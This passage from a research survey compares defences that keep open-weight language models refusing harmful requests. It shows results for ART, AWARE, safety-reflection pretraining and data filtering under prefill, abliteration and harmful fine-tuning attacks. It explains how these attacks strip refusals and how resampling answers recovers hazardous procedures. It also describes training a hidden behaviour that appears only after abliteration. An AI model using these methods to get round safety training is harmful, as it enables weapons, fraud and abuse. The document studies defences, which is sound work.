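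The approximation $P(H) \approx ac$ suggests why an ordinary test would show little difference. The constraint barely slows the growth of $c$, the chance of a harmful continuation. After six steps, $c$ is 96% in the shallow model of the worked example and 73% in the deep one. If the chance $a$ of a harmful opening is the same in both, starting from the deep model cuts harm by about a quarter. From 4.6%, that is a drop of roughly one percentage point, or fewer than four requests.

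Recovery training should matter more when an attacker prefills the fine-tuned model. The table covers only ordinary requests, so it leaves out the case where the combination should help most. The combination also works only if a provider runs the fine-tuning. Someone who has downloaded the recovery-trained weights will fine-tune them with the ordinary loss, so the first column of the table applies.

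### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues added a simulated attack to training after finding that abliteration defeats SEAM and, less consistently, TAR. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), computes a refusal direction at every layer of the model. It deletes the one whose removal makes harmful answers most probable, which gives edited weights $\tilde\theta$. The training objective is then

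$$\min_\theta\; -\gamma_{\text{ar}}\log\big(L_h(\tilde\theta)+\varepsilon\big) \;+\; \gamma_{\text{ret}}\,L_+(\theta)$$

where $L_h$ is the cross-entropy loss on harmful answers, $L_+$ is the loss on acceptable ones and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The first term makes harmful answers less probable in the edited model, and the second preserves good behaviour in the unedited one. ART uses the same shortcut as TAR for the gradient of the attack term.

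The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails for Gemma3-1B-IT, a small Google model, before and after 200 steps of ART.

| Existing defence | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% → 0% | 20% → 5% | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% |
| SEAM | 7% → 0% | 16% → 2% | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% |
| TAR | 5% → 0% | 4% → 1% | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% |

According to the abstract, ART reduces the success of abliteration, prefilling and their combination "by 10%-20%". These must be percentage points, because ART cut prefill success by 75% to 88% in relative terms. Kuo and colleagues also describe TAR's reduction of fine-tuning success from 76.6% to 50.4% as 26%, which is the difference in points. Even in points, the range is loose, since adding ART to SEAM or TAR gave reductions from 3 points, for prefills against TAR, to 21 points, for abliteration against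 TAR.

The prefill was the same generic sentence that had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a better prefill would probably achieve more than 5%. ART also made the undefended Gemma model refuse 11.0% of harmless instructions, up from none. The rate rose from 3.0% to 9.0% for SEAM but fell from 13.5% to 5.0% for TAR. The quality of answers to harmless instructions, measured by their overlap with reference answers, changed by less than two points in each case.

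Kuo and colleagues tested a fine-tuning attack on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest film reviews labelled by sentiment.

| Defence | Harmful after fine-tuning | Harmful after abliteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
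| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, even though it trains the model to stay safe after a change to its weights. It prepares the model for one kind of edit, but an attacker's gradient steps can move the weights in any direction that makes harmful answers more probable. Applying ART on top of TAR kept most of the benefit of each method, but the combined model still failed on 43.0% of requests after fine-tuning and 67.0% after abliteration. Kuo and colleagues tested ART against prefills only on Gemma and against fine-tuning only on Llama, so neither model has results for both threats.

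### Recovery training inside a simulated fine-tuning attack

A more direct objective would ask the model to recover from harmful openings at the released weights and to do so again after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Let $L_{\text{rec}}$ be the loss on safety recovery examples, which trains a refusal after the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and $L_{\text{ben}}$ the loss on ordinary requests. With $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated run of harmful fine-tuning, a schematic nested objective is

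$$\min_\theta\;\; L_{\text{rec}}(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{rec}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \mu\,L_{\text{ben}}(\theta)$$

The first term targets prefills on the released model. The second also covers an attacker who fine-tunes the model a little and then prefills its answer. If $k$ is sometimes 0, both terms include plain refusals.

Most of the computation goes into the simulated attacks. With 64 attack steps, as in the original TAR, each training step needs 64 gradients for the attack and three for the losses, 67 in all. Recovery training needs two, one for the harmful requests and one for the ordinary ones. A run of 160 steps, the length Qi and colleagues used, would therefore take 10,720 gradient computations instead of 320, about 34 times as many. A run of 750 steps, which Kuo and colleagues used for TAR, would take about 50,000. That is a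 lot of computation for a research group but little compared with pretraining a large model. An exact gradient would need much more memory, because storing all 64 intermediate sets of weights for an eight-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per weight, takes about a terabyte. TAR's shortcut avoids storing them.

The harder problem is whether the second term can have a lasting effect. In the two-parameter worked example, the only way to keep $c$ below 5% after six attack steps is to start it at about 0.013%, or one in 7,400. Six more steps then take it from 5% to 73%, just as the first six do in the deep model. An objective that only lowers the starting point delays the attack by about as many steps as it simulated in training. To do better, it would have to make harmful continuations slower to learn, and TAR's modest results on refusals suggest that this is difficult.

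It is unclear whether anyone has trained the full nested objective. TAR simulates fine-tuning, but its refusal loss compares whole answers and includes no refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. ART simulates a different kind of attack and includes no recovery examples.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) comes close in structure and has the best evidence that nesting can work at all. The method trains a model under simulated abliteration while extra losses preserve the released model's refusals and ordinary behaviour. Unusually, the attacked model is meant to answer fluently but get critical details wrong, so that an attacker can't trust it.

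Russinovich isolated the effect of simulating abliteration by training Qwen3-14B, with or without the simulation, to write a meaningless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. On held-out prompts, the model trained with the simulation wrote the marker in 0.55% of answers before abliteration and 99.98% after. The model trained normally wrote it in 78.31% of answers before and 0.14% after. Training can therefore make a behaviour appear almost only after abliteration. However, abliteration is a single, simple edit that training can reproduce closely, whereas a fine-tuning attack can take thousands of steps on data the developer has never seen.

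In the main experiments, seven of eight models passed tests that Russinovich had fixed in advance. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained an error that a judge considered fatal to the procedure, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. Repeated tries weaken the protection. An attacker who collected 64 answers per request from Qwen3-14B and combined the details on which they agreed got a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts tested. An attacker with a perfect way to check each detail got one for 41.7%.

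By design, the method does nothing against prompt attacks, because the released model has to behave like the original. The same should hold for prefills, which also act on the released model. Russinovich assigns fine-tuning to a different family of defences, though he tests some fine-tuning cases. So the method has the form of the nested objective, but it addresses a different attack and has no recovery term.

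### AWARE: safety feedback during the customer's fine-tuning

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers can add safety feedback to that training. Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, call their version AWARE. For each request $x$ in the customer's data, the model being trained writes $k = 4$ answers $\hat y_i$, and a separate model, the verifier, scores the safety of each from 0 to 1. The loss mixes the customer's desired answer $y$ with a term that favours the safer of the model's own answers:

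$$-(1-\beta)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda\,\beta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat A_i \log \pi_\theta(\hat y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\hat A_i$ is the score of answer $i$ relative to the other answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the feedback. The weight $\beta$ depends on the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the four scores:

$$\beta = \big(1 - \gamma e^{-\sigma}\big)\big(1 - \mu^{\rho}\big), \quad \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

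If the mean is below 0.3 and the standard deviation is below 0.15, the model is reliably unsafe on that request. AWARE then discards the customer's answer and trains the model to refuse.

The printed formula for $\beta$ can't be quite right. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and with the reported setting $\gamma = 3$ the first bracket is negative for any $\sigma$ below 1.1. The weight would therefore always be zero, but Bhatt and colleagues plot it starting high and falling during training. A formula with $1 - e^{-\gamma\sigma}$ would match their description better.

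Bhatt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions mixed with harmful examples from BeaverTails. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful on the same 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained loss | AWARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 71.5% | 18.5% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 52.3% | 34.3% |
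| 40% | 96.5% | 68.3% | 34.9% |

The constrained loss was slightly better on clean data, but AWARE's results stayed almost the same as the harmful share grew. With 10% harmful data, AWARE also did better than the constrained loss on a 3B Llama model (22.5% against 32.7%) and on Qwen-2.5-7B (20.5% against 29.3%). AWARE did not reduce performance on the customer's task. A judge scored the factual quality of the 1B model's answers at 75.2 with AWARE and 74.2 with ordinary fine-tuning.

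Replacing answers accounts for much of the protection. Without that step, the harm rate at 10% harmful data was 65.2% instead of 33.7% (the paper gives slightly different rates for this setting in different tables). AWARE can therefore remain stable on heavily poisoned data partly because it stops training on much of that data. When Bhatt and colleagues raised the thresholds to replace more answers, the harm rate fell to 5.8%, but the score for factual quality also fell, to 52.1.

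The design may also explain why about a third of the requests still got harmful answers. The weight $\beta$ depends on the model's own answers, not the customer's. If the model still refuses a harmful request, its four refusals all get high scores, $\beta$ is close to zero, and the next step trains it on the customer's harmful answer at nearly full weight. AWARE therefore starts to correct the model only after its refusals have begun to weaken. This follows from the loss as written, but Bhatt and colleagues did not test it separately.

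They also prefilled the models with harmful openings of increasing length. Their default setup is fine-tuning on poisoned data, so this appears to test both threats together, which is rare. The harm rate of the constrained loss rose steeply with prefill length, as expected from a method that protects five tokens. AWARE had the lowest rate at every length. The plot shows a clear ordering, but the paper doesn't discuss the size of the gaps.

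AWARE did better when the verifier wrote a refusal for each request and avoided openings such as "I cannot" and "Sorry" than when it used fixed phrases. These refusals still begin at the first token, so they aren't examples of recovering from a harmful opening. The model probably practises recovery through its own sampled answers instead. A model that is being fine-tuned on harmful data often begins its answers harmfully, and the feedback then favours those that switch to refusing.

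AWARE needs four sampled answers and a verifier's scores for each training example, which Bhatt and colleagues list as a limitation. The verifier can be weak. A verifier with a billion parameters classified only 64.5% of BeaverTails examples correctly, but using it raised harm on the 1B model only from 33.7% to 37.3%. The larger limitation is that the protection exists only while AWARE runs. Bhatt and colleagues did not test whether a model trained this way stays safe if an attacker fine-tunes it again with an ordinary loss.

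### Regular safety checks in pretraining

Li and colleagues designed Safety Reflection Pretraining to make a model check for harm as it writes. The method splits each pretraining document into segments of up to 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment, and the pipeline inserts a short verdict after it, either safe or unsafe, with a category if unsafe. After an unsafe verdict, it also inserts the end-of-text token. The loss is still ordinary next-token prediction, so the model learns to write these verdicts about its own text and to stop after an unsafe one.

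They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on instruction data with verdicts added in the same way. The table shows which stage matters, measured by the share of answers that GPT-5.4-mini judged to comply with harmful requests. The judging favored the attacker by counting even vague compliance.

| Where training included verdicts | Prefill | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, DirectHarm4 |
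| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Pretraining alone did nothing against prefills, and verdicts in post-training achieved about four-fifths of the total reduction. Adding them in pretraining more than halved the remaining risk. This seems to be partly because the model got better at recognizing harm. In a separate classification test, the model with verdicts in both stages caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, and the one with verdicts only in post-training caught 80.4%. The shares they missed, 8.8% and 19.6%, are close to the success rates of the prefills, as one would expect if a prefill succeeds mainly when the model fails to notice that its answer is harmful. The failures also support this explanation, since the model with verdicts only in post-training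 more often failed by labelling unsafe text as safe.

The prefill was only the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. The model without verdicts complied 64.2% of the time, even though the post-training data included safety recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. A few recovery examples in a large general mixture don't seem to be enough for a model of this size.

Regular checks reduce ordinary ability only slightly. The average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense was 46.8 with verdicts and 47.6 without, and instruction-following was about the same. The labelling is expensive, though. Processing the 100 billion tokens took roughly 3,200 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips, so ten trillion tokens would take about 320,000 hours at the same rate. Checking less often would not obviously save money, because the number of tokens to classify stays the same. It also weakens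 the defence. In smaller models with 360 million parameters, prefills succeeded 21.2% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 39.4% with one every 300. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may need verdicts only in a later part of pretraining.

How well the method resists fine-tuning depends on who controls the process. Li and colleagues first assumed a provider that mixes about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data and, at inference, starts every answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Under these conditions, the model complied with 7.0% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning and 0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The baseline, which gives no verdicts, complied with more than 75% after harmful fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues removed both measures, as anyone with downloaded weights could, the model's rates rose to 79.5% after harmful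 fine-tuning and 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

The second measure is itself a prefill, so the protection after fine-tuning depends on the provider controlling the start of the answer, and a prefilling attacker takes over that control.

A variant called SRP-Hint illustrates the difference between the two goals. It adds a short hint to each verdict about what the next segment should say. Prefills succeeded 0.3% of the time against SRP-Hint, compared with 7.5% for the plain version. But after fine-tuning on school mathematics without the provider's measures, SRP-Hint complied with 33.5% of harmful requests, compared with 20.75% for the plain version. The hints did not help preserve safety under further training, and may have weakened it. The likely cause is that the customer's examples contain no verdicts, so training on them teaches the model to write without checking.

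### Safer pretraining data

Other developers change the pretraining text. In their 2025 work on safety pretraining, Maini and colleagues trained SafeLM on web text that they had filtered or rewritten to be safer. They also marked harmful passages with tags placed at random positions, so a tag could come before the passage it marked. Their decoding procedure, SafeBeam, uses the tags to avoid harmful text.

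In tests by Li and colleagues, SafeLM did little better than their ordinary baseline. Prefills succeeded 60.9% of the time against SafeLM and 64.2% against the baseline, and both rates rose above 75% after harmful fine-tuning. With SafeBeam, the rate for the fine-tuned SafeLM was still above 60%. SafeLM also refused many harmless requests and scored about half as well as the baseline on strict instruction-following, although its developers had trained it on six times as much text. Li and colleagues developed a competing method, but the gaps are large.

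Filtering dangerous material out of the data has a better theoretical case than rewriting it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering builds tamper resistance into open-weight models. The idea extends naturally to prefills. Let $q$ be the chance that a model knows enough to give a useful answer to a harmful request. Then

$$P(\text{useful harm} \mid x) \approx a\,c\,q$$

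A prefill sets $a$ to 1, and thorough fine-tuning drives both $a$ and $c$ towards 1. Neither attack by itself adds knowledge, so harm stays at or below $q$. If filtering cut $q$ from 100% to 10% in the shallow model of the worked example, a prefill would succeed 9.5% of the time instead of 95%, and removing refusals completely would bring the rate to 10%. Filtering could also make resampling less effective. A model that lacks a fact altogether will usually lack it on every try, so asking 100 times helps only if the model guesses correctly and the attacker can recognise the right guess.

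Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is the only approach here with one mechanism that works against prefills, fine-tuning and abliteration alike. The results of TAR's knowledge version support this reasoning. But a single gradient step on harmless text undid most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested. Training a model to hide knowledge it has already learned is much weaker than never teaching it. Filtering the training data avoids teaching it but, as Russinovich points out, can't protect models that developers have already trained.

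The argument fails if the model can infer the missing knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld, a synthetic world in which invented compounds cause invented health outcomes, some of them dangerous. Asking what a compound does is allowed, because a patient might ask about side effects, but asking which compound causes a dangerous outcome is harmful. They trained small models from scratch, some on data from which they had removed every text that answered a harmful question. They then tested the models by prefilling their answers and, separately, by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

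| Pretraining data | Prefill | After benign fine-tuning | Accuracy on allowed questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful texts filtered out | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Harmful texts rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| All mention of dangerous outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Filtered, with regular safety verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The filtered models were trained on text saying that a compound causes an outcome, and they could often answer the reverse question, although no training text answered it. Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes prevented this, but also removed much of the information the models needed to answer legitimate questions. The inference is easy in the invented world because reversing a stated fact takes one step, while the harmful procedures that worry governments usually take many. The result still shows that $q$ depends on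 everything a model can infer from its data, and a filter for harmful documents will miss part of that.

An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a technical document into the prompt, or connecting the model to a search tool, and asking for an explanation or a plan. Filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to read and combine them, so $q$ for such a request may be close to its value before filtering. The defense then depends on refusals again, and with open weights a prefill or a short fine-tuning run will remove them. A prefill can carry the missing facts as well as the agreeable opening. Fine-tuning data can also teach them, but this should take much more material than the 100 examples that undid Llama-2's refusals, and the attacker has to find it first. Someone who already has a complete and correct procedure gains little from the model. The difficult cases are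 those where an attacker has scattered pieces and needs help putting them together.

For many kinds of harm, $q$ is close to 1 whatever the filter removes. A model that can write a persuasive letter can write a fraudulent one, and a model that knows how people argue can produce harassment or propaganda. No developer could filter out that knowledge without ruining the model. Filtering is therefore most promising for requests like the 179 in the prefill survey, which mostly concern weapons that require specialised knowledge. For fraud, abuse and deception, a developer still needs a model that refuses even when its response is prefilled with a harmful opening, and that keeps refusing after further training.
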